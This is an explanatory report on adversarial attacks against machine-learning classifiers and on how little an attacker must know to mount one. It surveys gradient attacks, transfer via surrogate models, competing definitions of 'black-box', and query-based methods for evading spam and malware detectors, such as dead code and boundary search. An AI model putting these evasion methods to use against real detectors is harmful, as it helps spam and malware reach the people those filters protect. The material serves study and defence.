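# Is a truly black-box adversarial attack possible?

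## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the idea of a black box

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier misclassify it. For example, spammers add innocent words to an email so that a filter lets it through, and researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a vision system misreads them. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker can see everything inside the classifier, and black-box when the attacker cannot see inside. Even a black-box attacker seems to know something, such as what the classifier is for or where to send it an input. The minimum knowledge an attack requires matters to anyone who runs a classifier and keeps its workings secret, because secrecy stops only the attackers who need to know those workings.

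### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a program that assigns one of several labels to an input, such as an image or a file. It uses the numbers that represent the input (pixel brightnesses for an image, perhaps word counts for an email) to compute a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. Many classifiers also rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Users read these rescaled scores as confidences, for example 0.9 for "panda" and 0.06 for "bear".

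The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that set how much each part of the input counts. To set them, developers collect training data, meaning examples with correct labels, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until a measure of error, the loss, is small on those examples. A deployed system usually also preprocesses each input by resizing, cropping or compressing it before passing it to the model. Complete knowledge of a classifier would therefore include its architecture (the layout of the calculation), parameters, training data and preprocessing.

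### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier mislabel it, though a person would usually still label it correctly. The classifier the attacker wants to fool is the target model. An attacker may want one particular wrong label or accept any wrong label.

The task would be trivial without a limit on how much the attacker can alter the input. An attacker could swap a photograph of a panda for one of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, often written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the budget most often caps the change to each pixel, but it can instead cap the overall size of the change or the number of pixels changed. These limits are stand-ins for the attacker's actual need to preserve the input's meaning or function, such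 as keeping altered malware able to run.

A linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, shows how a small budget can be enough. Take an image of 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier returns "cat" if the sum is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Fifty pixels have the weight +1 and fifty have the weight −1. In one picture of a cat, the +1 pixels all have brightness 0.53 and the −1 pixels 0.47, so the sum is

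50 × 0.53 − 50 × 0.47 = 3, and the label is "cat".

An attacker with a budget of 0.04 darkens every +1 pixel by 0.04 and brightens every −1 pixel by the same amount:

50 × 0.49 − 50 × 0.51 = −1, and the label is "dog".

Each change moved the sum by only 0.04, but a hundred of them moved it by 4. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If an attacker can change each of n input values by up to ε, and the weights have average size m, the attacker can shift the sum by up to ε × m × n. For a fixed change per pixel, the shift grows with the number of pixels. In an image of 10,000 pixels with weights of the same size as before, changing each pixel by 0.0004 would also shift the sum by 4. That change is about a tenth of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

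The attacker in this example only had to know whether each pixel's weight was positive or negative, and could be wrong about a few, but guessing would almost certainly fail. Someone who tossed a coin for each pixel would push the sum up about as often as down. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about random noise, whose expected effect on such a sum is zero. Flipping the label would take at least 88 correct guesses out of 100, and the chance of that is about one in a quadrillion.

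### White-box access and gradients

An attacker with white-box access knows the target model completely, including its parameters. If the model is a linear classifier, the attacker can read off the signs of the weights. In a neural network, the effect of a pixel on the scores depends on the other pixels, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The gradient is a list with one number for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that value increases. Developers compute gradients to train a network, using a procedure called backpropagation, and an attacker who has the model can run the same procedure on an input.

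Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack of one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each number in it. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one such step, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees a panda. They also tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε large enough for the changes to be visible but small enough to leave the digits legible. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong, and a neural network 89.4%.

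They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, and the success of a single straight step is decent evidence for that. Another possible explanation, mentioned by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004, and the use of gradients to find adversarial examples to two groups who discovered it independently in 2013. Later attackers replaced the single step with many smaller ones. Defenders have made some progress, mainly by training models on correctly labelled adversarial examples, but this usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues still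 consider building a classifier that is both accurate and resistant an open problem.

### Queries, surrogate models and transfer

Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial classifier, so the attacks open to them depend on what other access they have. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

A query is an input that the attacker sends to the target model to see its output. Cloud companies sell this kind of access, so an attacker may need only a customer account.

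How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the classifier returns. If the classifier in the cat example returns its sum, an attacker who brightens one pixel by 0.04 and sees the sum rise from 3.00 to 3.04 learns that the pixel's weight is positive. A hundred such queries reveal the sign of every weight. With label-only access, a query returns the predicted label but no score, so the answer is "cat" both times and the attacker learns almost nothing. Label-only attacks exist, but they have to search for inputs close to the point where the label changes.

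A surrogate model is one that the attacker holds and attacks in place of the target. The attacker may train it on auxiliary data (data that resemble the target's training data) or download a model that somebody else has trained. Either way, the attacker has white-box access to the surrogate and can use its gradients.

The attack then relies on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. In the cat example, transfer would require only that the two models agree on most of the signs. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task tend to agree in this way, and tested the idea on digits that had fooled one neural network. A simple, nearly linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the network in 54.6% of cases, while a model of a very different design did so in 16.0%.

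### Where the term "black box" comes from

Engineers call a system a black box when they study it only through its inputs and outputs. The term spread from radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control systems, discussed the idea in detail in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. He imagined an experimenter who is given a sealed device of alien origin, flips its switches, presses its buttons and writes down what happens. The experimenter can learn about the device only from that record. The record may be enough to predict the device's behaviour well, but not to determine how it works, because many different mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. This limit does not rule out an attack, since an attacker can fool a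 classifier by predicting its output without knowing how it produces that output.

Software testers adopted the term "black box" for checking a program against its specification without reading the code. In cryptography, an adversary in the black-box model can submit messages for encryption or decryption but cannot inspect the program or device that carries it out. The adversary often knows the cipher, since the design of a standard cipher like AES is public and only the key is secret. In the white-box model, the adversary has full access to the running implementation, which contains the key.

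In all of these fields, the person outside the box can still use it. Ashby's experimenter can press the buttons, the tester can run the program, and the adversary gets messages back. An attacker who cannot query the classifier has less access than any of them, and published definitions of a black-box attack differ on whether the attacker can make queries.

### What a penetration tester knows

Penetration testing is the closest of these uses to an actual attack. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes it as assessors mimicking real-world attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Jisc, the British body that provides digital services to universities, says in its guidance page *Penetration testing* that a "white box" test gives the testers full information, while a "black box" test presumes an attacker with no privileged knowledge about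 the systems.

A black-box tester in this sense still normally knows which system to test. Under the NIST guide, testing starts only after a planning phase in which the organisation gathers information on the assets to be assessed, sets the goals and documents management's approval. Testers also work under rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints that are in place before a test starts. The client may tell the testers very little else, not even a network address, but they must know whose systems they are testing. External tests often begin with public registration records, domain name servers and newsgroup postings, from which testers gather system names, network addresses and operating systems.

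Part of the reason is that a client can consent only to tests of its own network, and the guide warns that wireless scans can stray onto a neighbour's. Criminals do not ask for consent, so penetration testing cannot prove that every attacker needs a named target. It does illustrate that an attacker can know how a system works without knowing which system it is, or vice versa.

With a classifier, too, knowing where the target is can mean knowing the model's network address, the device it runs on, its place in a processing pipeline, or the physical place its sensor observes. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign knows the physical place that passing cars will observe but may know none of the rest.

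### Three strengths of the question

Whether a truly black-box attack is possible depends on how much the word "truly" takes away from the attacker. The question comes in three strengths:

- Can an attack succeed without the model's internals? The attacker has neither the architecture nor the parameters, but may send queries, know the task and hold relevant data.
- Can an attack succeed without internals or queries? The attacker cannot rehearse on the target, and has to prepare the input elsewhere. When the attacker also lacks the target's training data, researchers speak of a no-box attack. Even then the attacker may know what the classifier is for, and may hold auxiliary data or a surrogate model.
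- Can an attack succeed without any information about the target at all? This attacker does not know the task, the labels, the owner or the location in any of its senses, and so has no way to tell whether to alter an image, a sound recording or a file.

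## What the definitions grant the attacker, and whether any attacker knows nothing

Researchers use "black-box" for attackers with very different amounts of knowledge. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, called the usage inconsistent and asked researchers to state how much access they allow. Goodfellow's checklist covers the task (the kinds of input and output, and how much errors harm the defender), the learning algorithm and its details, the parameters, whether the attacker can send test inputs, and whether the answers include probabilities or only labels. Two attackers who both lack the parameters can differ on every other item.

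### Definitions from 2016 to 2025

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) allows the attacker only to choose inputs and observe the labels that the target returns. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or parameters and has no large set of training data. But the attack starts with a very small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit if the target classifies handwritten digits.

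Papernot, Goodfellow and McDaniel, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote one a year later with a much more generous definition. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives the black-box attacker the target's architecture, its training procedure and samples from the distribution the training data came from, but not the parameters or the random numbers used in training. One version of this attacker can query the target for labels, and another cannot query it at all. Tramèr and colleagues were testing defences that developers build in during training, so they wanted an attacker who knows about the defence. In their experiments, the attacker even had the target's own training data.

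In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) assume an attacker who cannot query the target and knows neither its training data nor what type of classifier it is. The attacker does know the feature representation, which is the full set of features, or input properties, that the classifier takes into account. A feature might be the brightness of one pixel or the presence of a certain instruction in a program. The attacker also collects data, ideally from the training distribution, to train a surrogate model.

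Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, reserve "black-box" for attackers who can query the classifier and call an attacker with no access to it "blind". The blind attacker still has a small set of labelled data from the training distribution.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) divides black-box attackers into three kinds. A non-adaptive attacker has access to the training distribution, and an adaptive attacker can query the target with chosen inputs. A "strict" attacker may lack the training distribution and cannot choose inputs, but can collect input-output pairs from the target. The paper compares this with a known-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which a codebreaker has some messages and their encrypted versions but did not choose the messages.

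In NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attackers as having minimal, and sometimes no, knowledge of the system. They may be able to query the model but have no other information about its training.

| Definition | Can the attacker query? | What else the attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Yes, for labels | A very small set of typical inputs | Architecture, parameters, training data |
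| Tramèr and colleagues | No in one version, for labels in the other | Architecture, training procedure, samples from the training distribution | Parameters, random numbers from training |
| Demontis and colleagues | No | Feature representation, self-collected data | Type of classifier, parameters, training data |
| Hosseini and colleagues, "blind" | No | A small labelled set from the training distribution | Any access to the classifier |
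| Chakraborty and colleagues, "strict" | No, but sees inputs with their outputs | The collected pairs | Choice of inputs, possibly the training distribution |
| NIST | Possibly | Minimal knowledge or none | Information about training |

These attackers can't be ranked from weak to strong, because the blind attacker has data from the right distribution but never sees an output, while the strict attacker sees outputs but may not have the data.

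Papers also differ on where "black-box" ends and "gray-box", the usual name for partial knowledge, begins. NIST's examples of gray-box knowledge include the architecture without the parameters, data distributed like the training data, and the feature representation. By that standard, the attackers in the Tramèr, Hosseini and Demontis papers are all gray-box. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first ten years, Biggio and Roli (2017) also used "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the features and trains a surrogate on collected data. A year later they co-wrote the Demontis paper, where the same formula for the attacker's knowledge is labelled "black-box". The only difference is that the 2017 attacker might also get feedback from the target.

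The term "zero knowledge" is no more reliable. Biggio and Roli use it as another name for a black-box attack, but in *ATHENA* (2020), a paper on combining many weak defences, a zero-knowledge attacker knows the undefended model's exact architecture and parameters but not that a defence is in place.

Newer papers still define "black-box" differently. The attacker in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) sees the top label through something like an online interface, which is close to Papernot's definition. *Q-FAKER* (2025), on attacks against text classifiers, uses "hard black-box" for an attacker who has no labels from the target, no access to its training data, and only one attempt. Readers therefore need the threat model to know what a "black-box attack" required.

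### What 164 published attacks assumed

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review), measured how researchers had spread their effort across these assumptions. They collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, 102 of them from major security and machine-learning conferences, in a search covering 2014 to 2023. They sorted the attacks along four dimensions:

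- Query access: whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final adversarial input.
- Feedback: whether a query returns only a label, the confidence scores of the top few labels, or the scores of all labels.
- Quality of auxiliary data: whether the attacker's data overlap completely, partly or not at all with the target's training data, judged by the distributions of images and labels.
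- Quantity of auxiliary data: whether the attacker has enough to train a useful model.

An attacker without queries gets no feedback, so the first two dimensions give four cases. Three levels of quality and two of quantity bring the total to 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them.

In eight of the empty combinations, the attacker has plenty of data, but from a source that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant situation in practice. An attacker targeting a medical image classifier can easily download ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, but probably cannot sample from the private data behind the classifier. In one of the other four empty combinations, the attacker sees only labels and has a little data that overlaps partly with the target's. In the remaining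 three, the attacker sees the scores of the top few labels. Only one attack in the review was designed for such scores, although Suya and colleagues consider them the feedback that commercial services are most likely to give.

An empty combination in the review could mean that an attack is impossible there or that nobody has tried. Suya and colleagues tested this in the top-scores case, which had only one existing attack, by adapting a method from a better-studied setting. The adapted attack clearly outperformed the existing one but mostly did worse than an attack that uses only labels. An attacker who sees both a score and a label can always ignore the score and run the label-only attack, so the extra information cannot make the problem harder. The poor results must therefore come from the methods, and the review's gaps are poor evidence that attacks there would fail.

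The attackers with the least knowledge in the review have no queries, no data overlapping with the target's and too little data to train a model. Most attacks in that group rely on a model trained by somebody else. Such a model can reveal a lot about the target if its training data resembled the target's, so Suya and colleagues grade these attacks by the training data of the borrowed model. They found only one successful attack that didn't use a borrowed model. It manipulates the frequencies in an image (its coarse and fine patterns). Even its inventors knew that the target would be an image classifier, as did every other attacker in the review, which covers only attacks on image classifiers.

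### The argument that every attacker knows something

By 2017, several groups had reported attacks that needed queries to the target but no substantial knowledge of its features, learning algorithm or training data. Biggio and Roli argued that this description needed clarifying, though they did not dispute the results.

Their argument starts from the task. An attacker knows, as any user would, whether the classifier recognises objects in pictures or separates malware from harmless software. Anyone who knows the task also knows roughly what the training data look like. If a network tells animals apart, its developers must have trained it on pictures of those animals. The attacker lacks the exact pictures but has some idea of what kind to collect.

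Biggio and Roli also point out that an alteration can change a classifier's output only if it changes a feature the classifier uses. A malware detector, for example, may use static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the program and records its behaviour. An attacker can safely add instructions that never run, because they cannot break the malware. This dead code may change a static detector's verdict, because it changes the code being examined. Under dynamic analysis, the program behaves exactly as before, so the verdict stays the same however much dead code the attacker adds. The attacker therefore also learns nothing about how to evade the detector from querying it with such files.

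Biggio and Roli conclude that an attacker may have only partial knowledge of the features but must have some. They write what an attacker knows as four items: the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f and the parameters w. A hat over a letter marks limited knowledge of that item.

White-box: (D, X, f, w)

"Zero-knowledge" black-box: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

The second attacker has an incomplete version of every item, and none of the four is missing.

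Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019), in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, repeat the argument for detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker knows that the detector was trained on harmless and malicious PDFs, and has an idea of which changes to a PDF might work. Whether a change works can depend heavily on where it goes. In one attack they review, attackers with white-box access added content after the marker that ends a PDF file. This worked against the detector they chose, but Maiorca and colleagues note that better parsing would easily counter it. Presumably a detector that stopped reading at the marker would never register the addition. Maiorca and colleagues' table of knowledge levels uses the same mark for "partially known" and "unknown", so a reader of the table alone would miss the distinction between partial knowledge and none.

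Papernot and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their attacker must have at least partial knowledge of the target's input, such as images or text, and of its expected output, in order to choose a suitable design for the surrogate model. One of their failed trials also supports the point about training data. When they used random noise as queries, the surrogate did not learn from the answers, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the target normally receives. In their method, at least, an attacker with no idea of a typical input could not choose useful queries.

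Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) take the argument furthest in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, claiming that an attack would be impossible without any knowledge of the features or of which changes to make. They state this in a single sentence and offer no proof.

"Impossible" is too strong, though the argument for this is the report's own and not a published reply. Biggio and Roli's example proves that the change must affect what the classifier measures, but not that the attacker must know beforehand that it will. An attacker who inserts dead code without having heard of static or dynamic analysis may still evade a static detector. Gressel and colleagues, who work on detectors of phishing websites, themselves note that adding images and links to a phishing page also increases the amount of text and the number of link tags in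 its code. An attacker can therefore alter features without having thought about them.

An attacker with queries can also start out ignorant and learn which changes matter. Biggio and Roli allow for this when they write that the attacker knows, "or has to get to know", the kind of features. Without queries, an ignorant attacker depends on luck, and the odds vary enormously. Guessing whether a detector is static or dynamic is a choice between two options, whereas guessing the pixel signs in the earlier cat example would succeed about once in a quadrillion attempts. The argument therefore works well for attackers who succeed reliably, but less well for every possible success.

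### The reply that a black box only hides the inside

One can accept everything Biggio and Roli say about the task and still hold that black-box attacks exist, because the term may only ever have referred to a model's internals. Papernot and colleagues define black-box attacks as those in which adversaries "need not know internal details of a system to compromise it". *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) likewise defines them by the attacker's lack of internal knowledge of the model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), on detectors for Windows program files, has a stricter definition, in which the attacker knows nothing about the model except its output, but even this attacker knows that the model detects malware. If the term refers only to internals, knowing the task doesn't stop an attack from being black-box,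 just as a label reading "amplifier" doesn't show the engineer what is inside the sealed case.

Biggio and Roli do not really disagree, since they keep "black-box" as the name of the setting after explaining what its attacker knows. They object to the idea that such an attacker knows nothing, and they are right about that.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, disagree with the reply. They hold that a black-box attacker should have no knowledge of the target. For attacks that rely on transfer, they rule out knowledge of the training data, the number of labels and the labels themselves. Most published transfer attacks don't meet this standard. Researchers tested most of the 18 techniques that Jalwana and colleagues list on surrogate and target models with overlapping training data. They argue that such tests exaggerate the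 danger from an outsider.

Even Jalwana and colleagues make one exception. They let the attacker assume that the target can predict the label of the image in question, since otherwise nobody could measure whether the attack worked. An attacker who assumes this already knows a good deal, namely that the target classifies images and that one of its labels fits this image. For their experiments, they downloaded about two million pictures matching the labels of ImageNet, then attacked models trained on ImageNet. They collected the pictures independently of the target's training data, but the attack still depended on knowing what sorts of things the target could recognise.

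Their complaint about training data is more convincing than their definition. The parameters are easy to place inside the box and the task outside it, but training data don't fit neatly in either place. The data are usually not part of the running classifier, so an attacker could have them without seeing any internals. But an attacker with the same data can train a surrogate that closely resembles the target. Papernot and colleagues seem to have recognised this problem, because they list the training data separately from the internals and deny the attacker both.

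Under Biggio and Roli's inference from the task to the data, an attacker who knows that a network recognises animals can collect pictures of animals, but still doesn't know which species, cameras or backgrounds the developers used. Suya and colleagues make quality of data a separate dimension for this reason, and they cite evidence that attacks can become much less successful when the attacker's data overlaps little with the target's training data. A researcher who gives the attacker the target's own training set assumes far more than knowledge of the task.

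It makes sense to use "black-box" to mean "without access to the model's internals", as most of these definitions do, and to report the attacker's data and queries separately. An attack can then be truly black-box even if the attacker knows the task.

### Four things "location" can mean

None of the definitions in the table lists knowledge of the target's location separately, so the analysis of location below is original reasoning, with examples from published work. An attacker might know any of the four things named earlier.

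**The network address.** The attacker described by Papernot and colleagues queries an online classifier, and so needs its address or some other working connection to the model. The blind attacker described by Hosseini and colleagues makes no queries and can do all the preparation without an address.

An attacker can know exactly which server, phone or car computer runs a classifier and still have only black-box access to the model. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who has the target model on their own hardware, inside a secure enclave, which is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted. This attacker can query the model without limit but cannot read its parameters.

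An attacker may know where the model sits in a processing pipeline. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the pipeline of an automated vehicle, which collects an image with a camera, converts it to digital form, passes it to a model and acts on the result. An attacker who knows the stages before the model can prepare for them, for example by avoiding fine changes that resizing would blur away. Knowing the pipeline does not let the attacker query the model, however. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker may have no direct access to the query interface of a model inside a larger system, such as a self-driving car.

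**The physical place that a sensor observes.** In the earlier example of stickers on a stop sign, the attacker has to choose a sign that cameras will see, but does not have to choose a particular car.

An attack may need one of these and none of the others, so the claim that "the attacker must know where the model is" can be true in one sense and false in another. The claim also conflates knowledge with access. NIST treats query access as one of six capabilities an attacker may have, and classifies the attacker's knowledge separately. Likewise, an attack works only if the altered input reaches the model, but the attacker does not have to know the route it takes.

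Knowing where a classifier runs is neither necessary nor sufficient for access to it. In an example from Suya and colleagues, an attacker wants to get malware past a victim's detector but cannot query the detector, and can only send files to it through the victim. The attacker might email the file, and the victim's own software would pass it to the detector. The attacker need not know whether the detector runs on the victim's laptop, on a mail server or in a data centre abroad. Someone else may know a classifier's network address but have no password for it.

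The email attacker knows the victim's address, which is one end of the route. It is unclear whether an attacker could succeed without knowing the address.

### Scattering altered inputs

Someone could alter a large number of photographs and post them all over the web without knowing which classifiers will process them. Some may reach a search engine, a content filter or a student's project, and many will reach no classifier at all. This attacker doesn't know any network address, device or pipeline, or any place that a particular sensor observes.

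An attack needs a target, but this person has one, since a target can be whatever fits a description. Someone who scatters nails on a road attacks the tyres of whoever drives past, without knowing any of the drivers. Biggio and Roli describe a similar category, the "indiscriminate" attack, which is aimed at any user or service rather than a specific one. They seem to mean the users of one known system, so applying the category to many unknown systems extends it. Goodfellow's definition of an adversarial example also fits the scattered photographs, because it requires that someone design the input to cause a mistake but explicitly does not require that the mistake happen.

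A better objection is that the scatterer does know something about location, because posting photographs on the web makes sense only if classifiers process photographs from the web. A sensible scatterer would know this, but it is general knowledge about how people use classifiers and doesn't identify a particular one. The attack can also succeed without this knowledge, because an altered photograph that reaches a classifier can fool it whatever the attacker's reasons for posting it.

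What such knowledge does is raise the yield. If an attacker releases N inputs, a share p of them reaches some classifier, and the alteration fools the classifier in a share q of those cases, the expected number of successes is

N × p × q.

If an attacker released a million photographs (N), one in a thousand reached a classifier (p), and one in a hundred of those fooled it (q), the attacker could expect ten successes. Knowing more about where classifiers get their inputs would raise p, and knowing more about the classifiers would raise q. A large N can make up for ignorance of both, provided that neither p nor q is zero and that each input costs little to release, which is true of photographs but not of road signs.

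An attack is therefore possible without knowing the target's location in any of the four senses. But scattering still requires knowledge of tasks. The attacker in this example chose photographs, chose a kind of alteration that tends to fool image classifiers, and perhaps tested it on a surrogate. Without any of this, the attacker would just be making arbitrary changes to arbitrary files. Whether that could ever succeed depends on what counts as success.

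### What should count as success

Every classifier makes some mistakes on unaltered inputs. In a 2017 study, Hosseini and colleagues trained traffic-sign classifiers using Amazon's and Microsoft's machine-learning services. The Amazon classifier labelled 72.81% of unaltered test signs correctly and the Microsoft one 85.76%, while the researchers' own neural network, trained on the same signs, reached 97.77%. An "attacker" who submitted the test signs unchanged to the Amazon classifier would have seen more than a quarter of them mislabelled.

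Published measures of success differ in whether they count these natural errors. Tramèr and colleagues use the plain error rate, the share of altered inputs whose label is wrong, so the idle attacker on the Amazon classifier would score 27%. Suya and colleagues follow the evaluations they review and consider only inputs that the target labelled correctly before the alteration, so the idle attacker scores zero. Papernot and colleagues state the attacker's aim as a wrong label, but their formula requires only that the altered input get a different label from the original. Taken literally, it would also count as a success an alteration that accidentally corrected a mistake.

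An error rate alone may not show how many correct classifications an attack broke. Suppose a classifier gets 27 of 100 unaltered signs wrong, and 40 wrong after an attack. If the original 27 all stayed wrong, the attack broke 13 of the 73 signs that had been right, or 18%. If the alterations corrected all 27, the attack broke 40 of the 73, or 55%. To distinguish these cases, we have to compare the classifier's answer for each sign before and after the alteration. The choice of measure hardly matters for a classifier that is nearly always right, such as the handwritten-digit network of Hosseini and colleagues, which has 99.35% accuracy.

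Natural errors can also be useful to an attacker. Goodfellow describes a "test set attack", in which someone searches for one unaltered input that the classifier gets wrong and then sends it repeatedly. This is a real threat, but the attacker still has some knowledge, having learned that this classifier fails on this input.

For the question of how little an attacker can know, two conditions for a successful attack seem reasonable, though the combination is this report's own reasoning and not an established standard. The classifier should label the original input correctly and the altered one incorrectly, which excludes natural errors. The attack should also succeed more often than random changes of the same size would, which excludes cases where the classifier is so fragile that any disturbance would cause an error and the attacker's choice of alteration contributed nothing.

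The scatterer can meet both conditions. In the invented example above, 1,000 photographs reach a classifier. If classifiers get 5% of ordinary photographs wrong, about 50 would have been mislabeled anyway, and the alterations cause ten more errors. Counting all 60 as successes would exaggerate the attack sixfold. The ten are genuine successes if random changes of the same size would have caused fewer errors. The scatterer doesn't need to find out about any of them for the attack to have worked, although knowing would help in planning the next one.

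Someone making arbitrary changes to arbitrary files can meet the second condition only by chance, because those changes are themselves the random ones. An attack without any information therefore fails this standard almost by definition. If we drop the second condition and count lucky successes, such an attack is possible, but its success depends entirely on how fragile the classifier is and how many inputs the attacker can send.

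## Theorems on how much an attacker must know

Biggio and Roli use examples to argue that every attacker knows something. Other researchers, some of them years earlier, have proved theorems about how many queries an attacker needs, or what an attacker can achieve without any. Each theorem starts from an exact list of what the attacker has, and none of these lists is empty.

### Evading a filter by experiment

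Early theoretical work on evading classifiers assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to experiment. Their attacker has:

- label-only queries on any input
- one input that the classifier labels malicious and one that it labels harmless
- the list of features the classifier uses
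- a cost for every change, such as one unit for each word added to a spam message or disguised in it.

The attacker begins with an ideal message, the spam with the best sales pitch, and looks for the smallest change that gets it past the filter. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if the attacker can always find that change with a number of queries that, roughly, grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. A weaker definition only requires the attacker to find a change within a fixed factor of the smallest.

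Linear classifiers whose features can take any numerical value are learnable in this weaker sense, and the factor can be as close to 1 as the attacker likes. In the earlier cat example, a label-only query revealed almost nothing because the picture was too far from the point where the label changes. Lowd and Meek's attacker finds that point first. The attacker starts from the malicious input and changes one feature at a time to match the harmless input until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. By repeatedly halving the change to that feature, the attacker finds an input almost exactly on the boundary. From there, the attacker moves each of the other features until the label flips again, and the distance needed reveals that feature's relative weight. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

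This method fails when features are simply present or absent, like words in an email, because the attacker can't approach the boundary in small steps. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method for it is known. If every change counts equally, the attacker can still evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the harmless message and treats it as a list of changes to the spam, drops every unnecessary change, then replaces pairs of changes with single ones until no such replacement gets past the filter. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to classifiers that split the inputs into two regions, one of which is convex (it has no dents or holes). They also found that an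 attacker can evade such a classifier with close to the smallest possible change, without reconstructing its boundary.

Queries do not always help this much. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that lets through exactly two messages. The attacker already has one of them, and can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about a quadrillion. An attacker who doesn't care which message gets through needs no queries, because the message they already have gets through. How much an attacker must learn therefore depends partly on what the attacker wants.

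Lowd and Meek tried the yes-or-no method on two linear spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker knew only a list of English words. With a list of 23,000 words, the attack took a median of 261,000 queries and 23 word changes against the first filter, and 119,000 queries and 10 word changes against the second. With only the 1,000 words most common in the training messages, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 queries, but the attack had to change a few more words. A list of 1,000 random words from the filters' features did about as well, so knowing which words were common helped very little. The attack could not start in 16.3% of runs against the first filter and 27.6% against the second, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the label.

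Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and say that an attacker who knows the subject could succeed with far fewer queries. They explicitly set aside the problem of how an attacker finds out which features a classifier uses. Biggio and Roli later made that problem central to their argument.

### The least number of queries

Lowd and Meek proved that a certain number of queries is enough, and *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) examines how many are necessary.

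The attacker sends some yes-or-no queries and then commits to a perturbation rule, which specifies a change within the budget for every possible input. The rule defeats the classifier if it causes at least half the error rate that a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power could cause. For example, if the white-box attacker could cause errors on 60% of inputs, the rule must cause errors on at least 30%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can find such a rule with a failure probability of at most κ, where κ is small.

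The attacker does not know which training examples the developers happened to collect. As far as the attacker can tell, the target could be any of the classifiers that the learning algorithm might have produced from different examples. Let p be the largest share of these possible classifiers that any single rule defeats. Głuch and Urbanke's first theorem is then

number of queries ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p).

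The proof is a counting argument. With q yes-or-no queries, the attacker can receive at most 2^q different patterns of answers, and so can choose among at most 2^q rules. Each rule defeats at most a share p of the possible classifiers, so together they defeat at most a share 2^q × p. This product must be at least 1 − κ.

Suppose the attacker may fail 1% of the time (κ = 0.01) and no rule defeats more than one possible classifier in a thousand (p = 0.001). Then (1 − κ)/p is 990, whose base-2 logarithm is about 9.95, so the attacker needs at least 10 queries. Nine queries can lead to only 512 different rules, which together defeat at most 51.2% of the possible classifiers. Now suppose that one rule defeats 99% of them (p = 0.99). The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the bound is zero queries. The attacker needs none, because using that rule succeeds 99% of the time.

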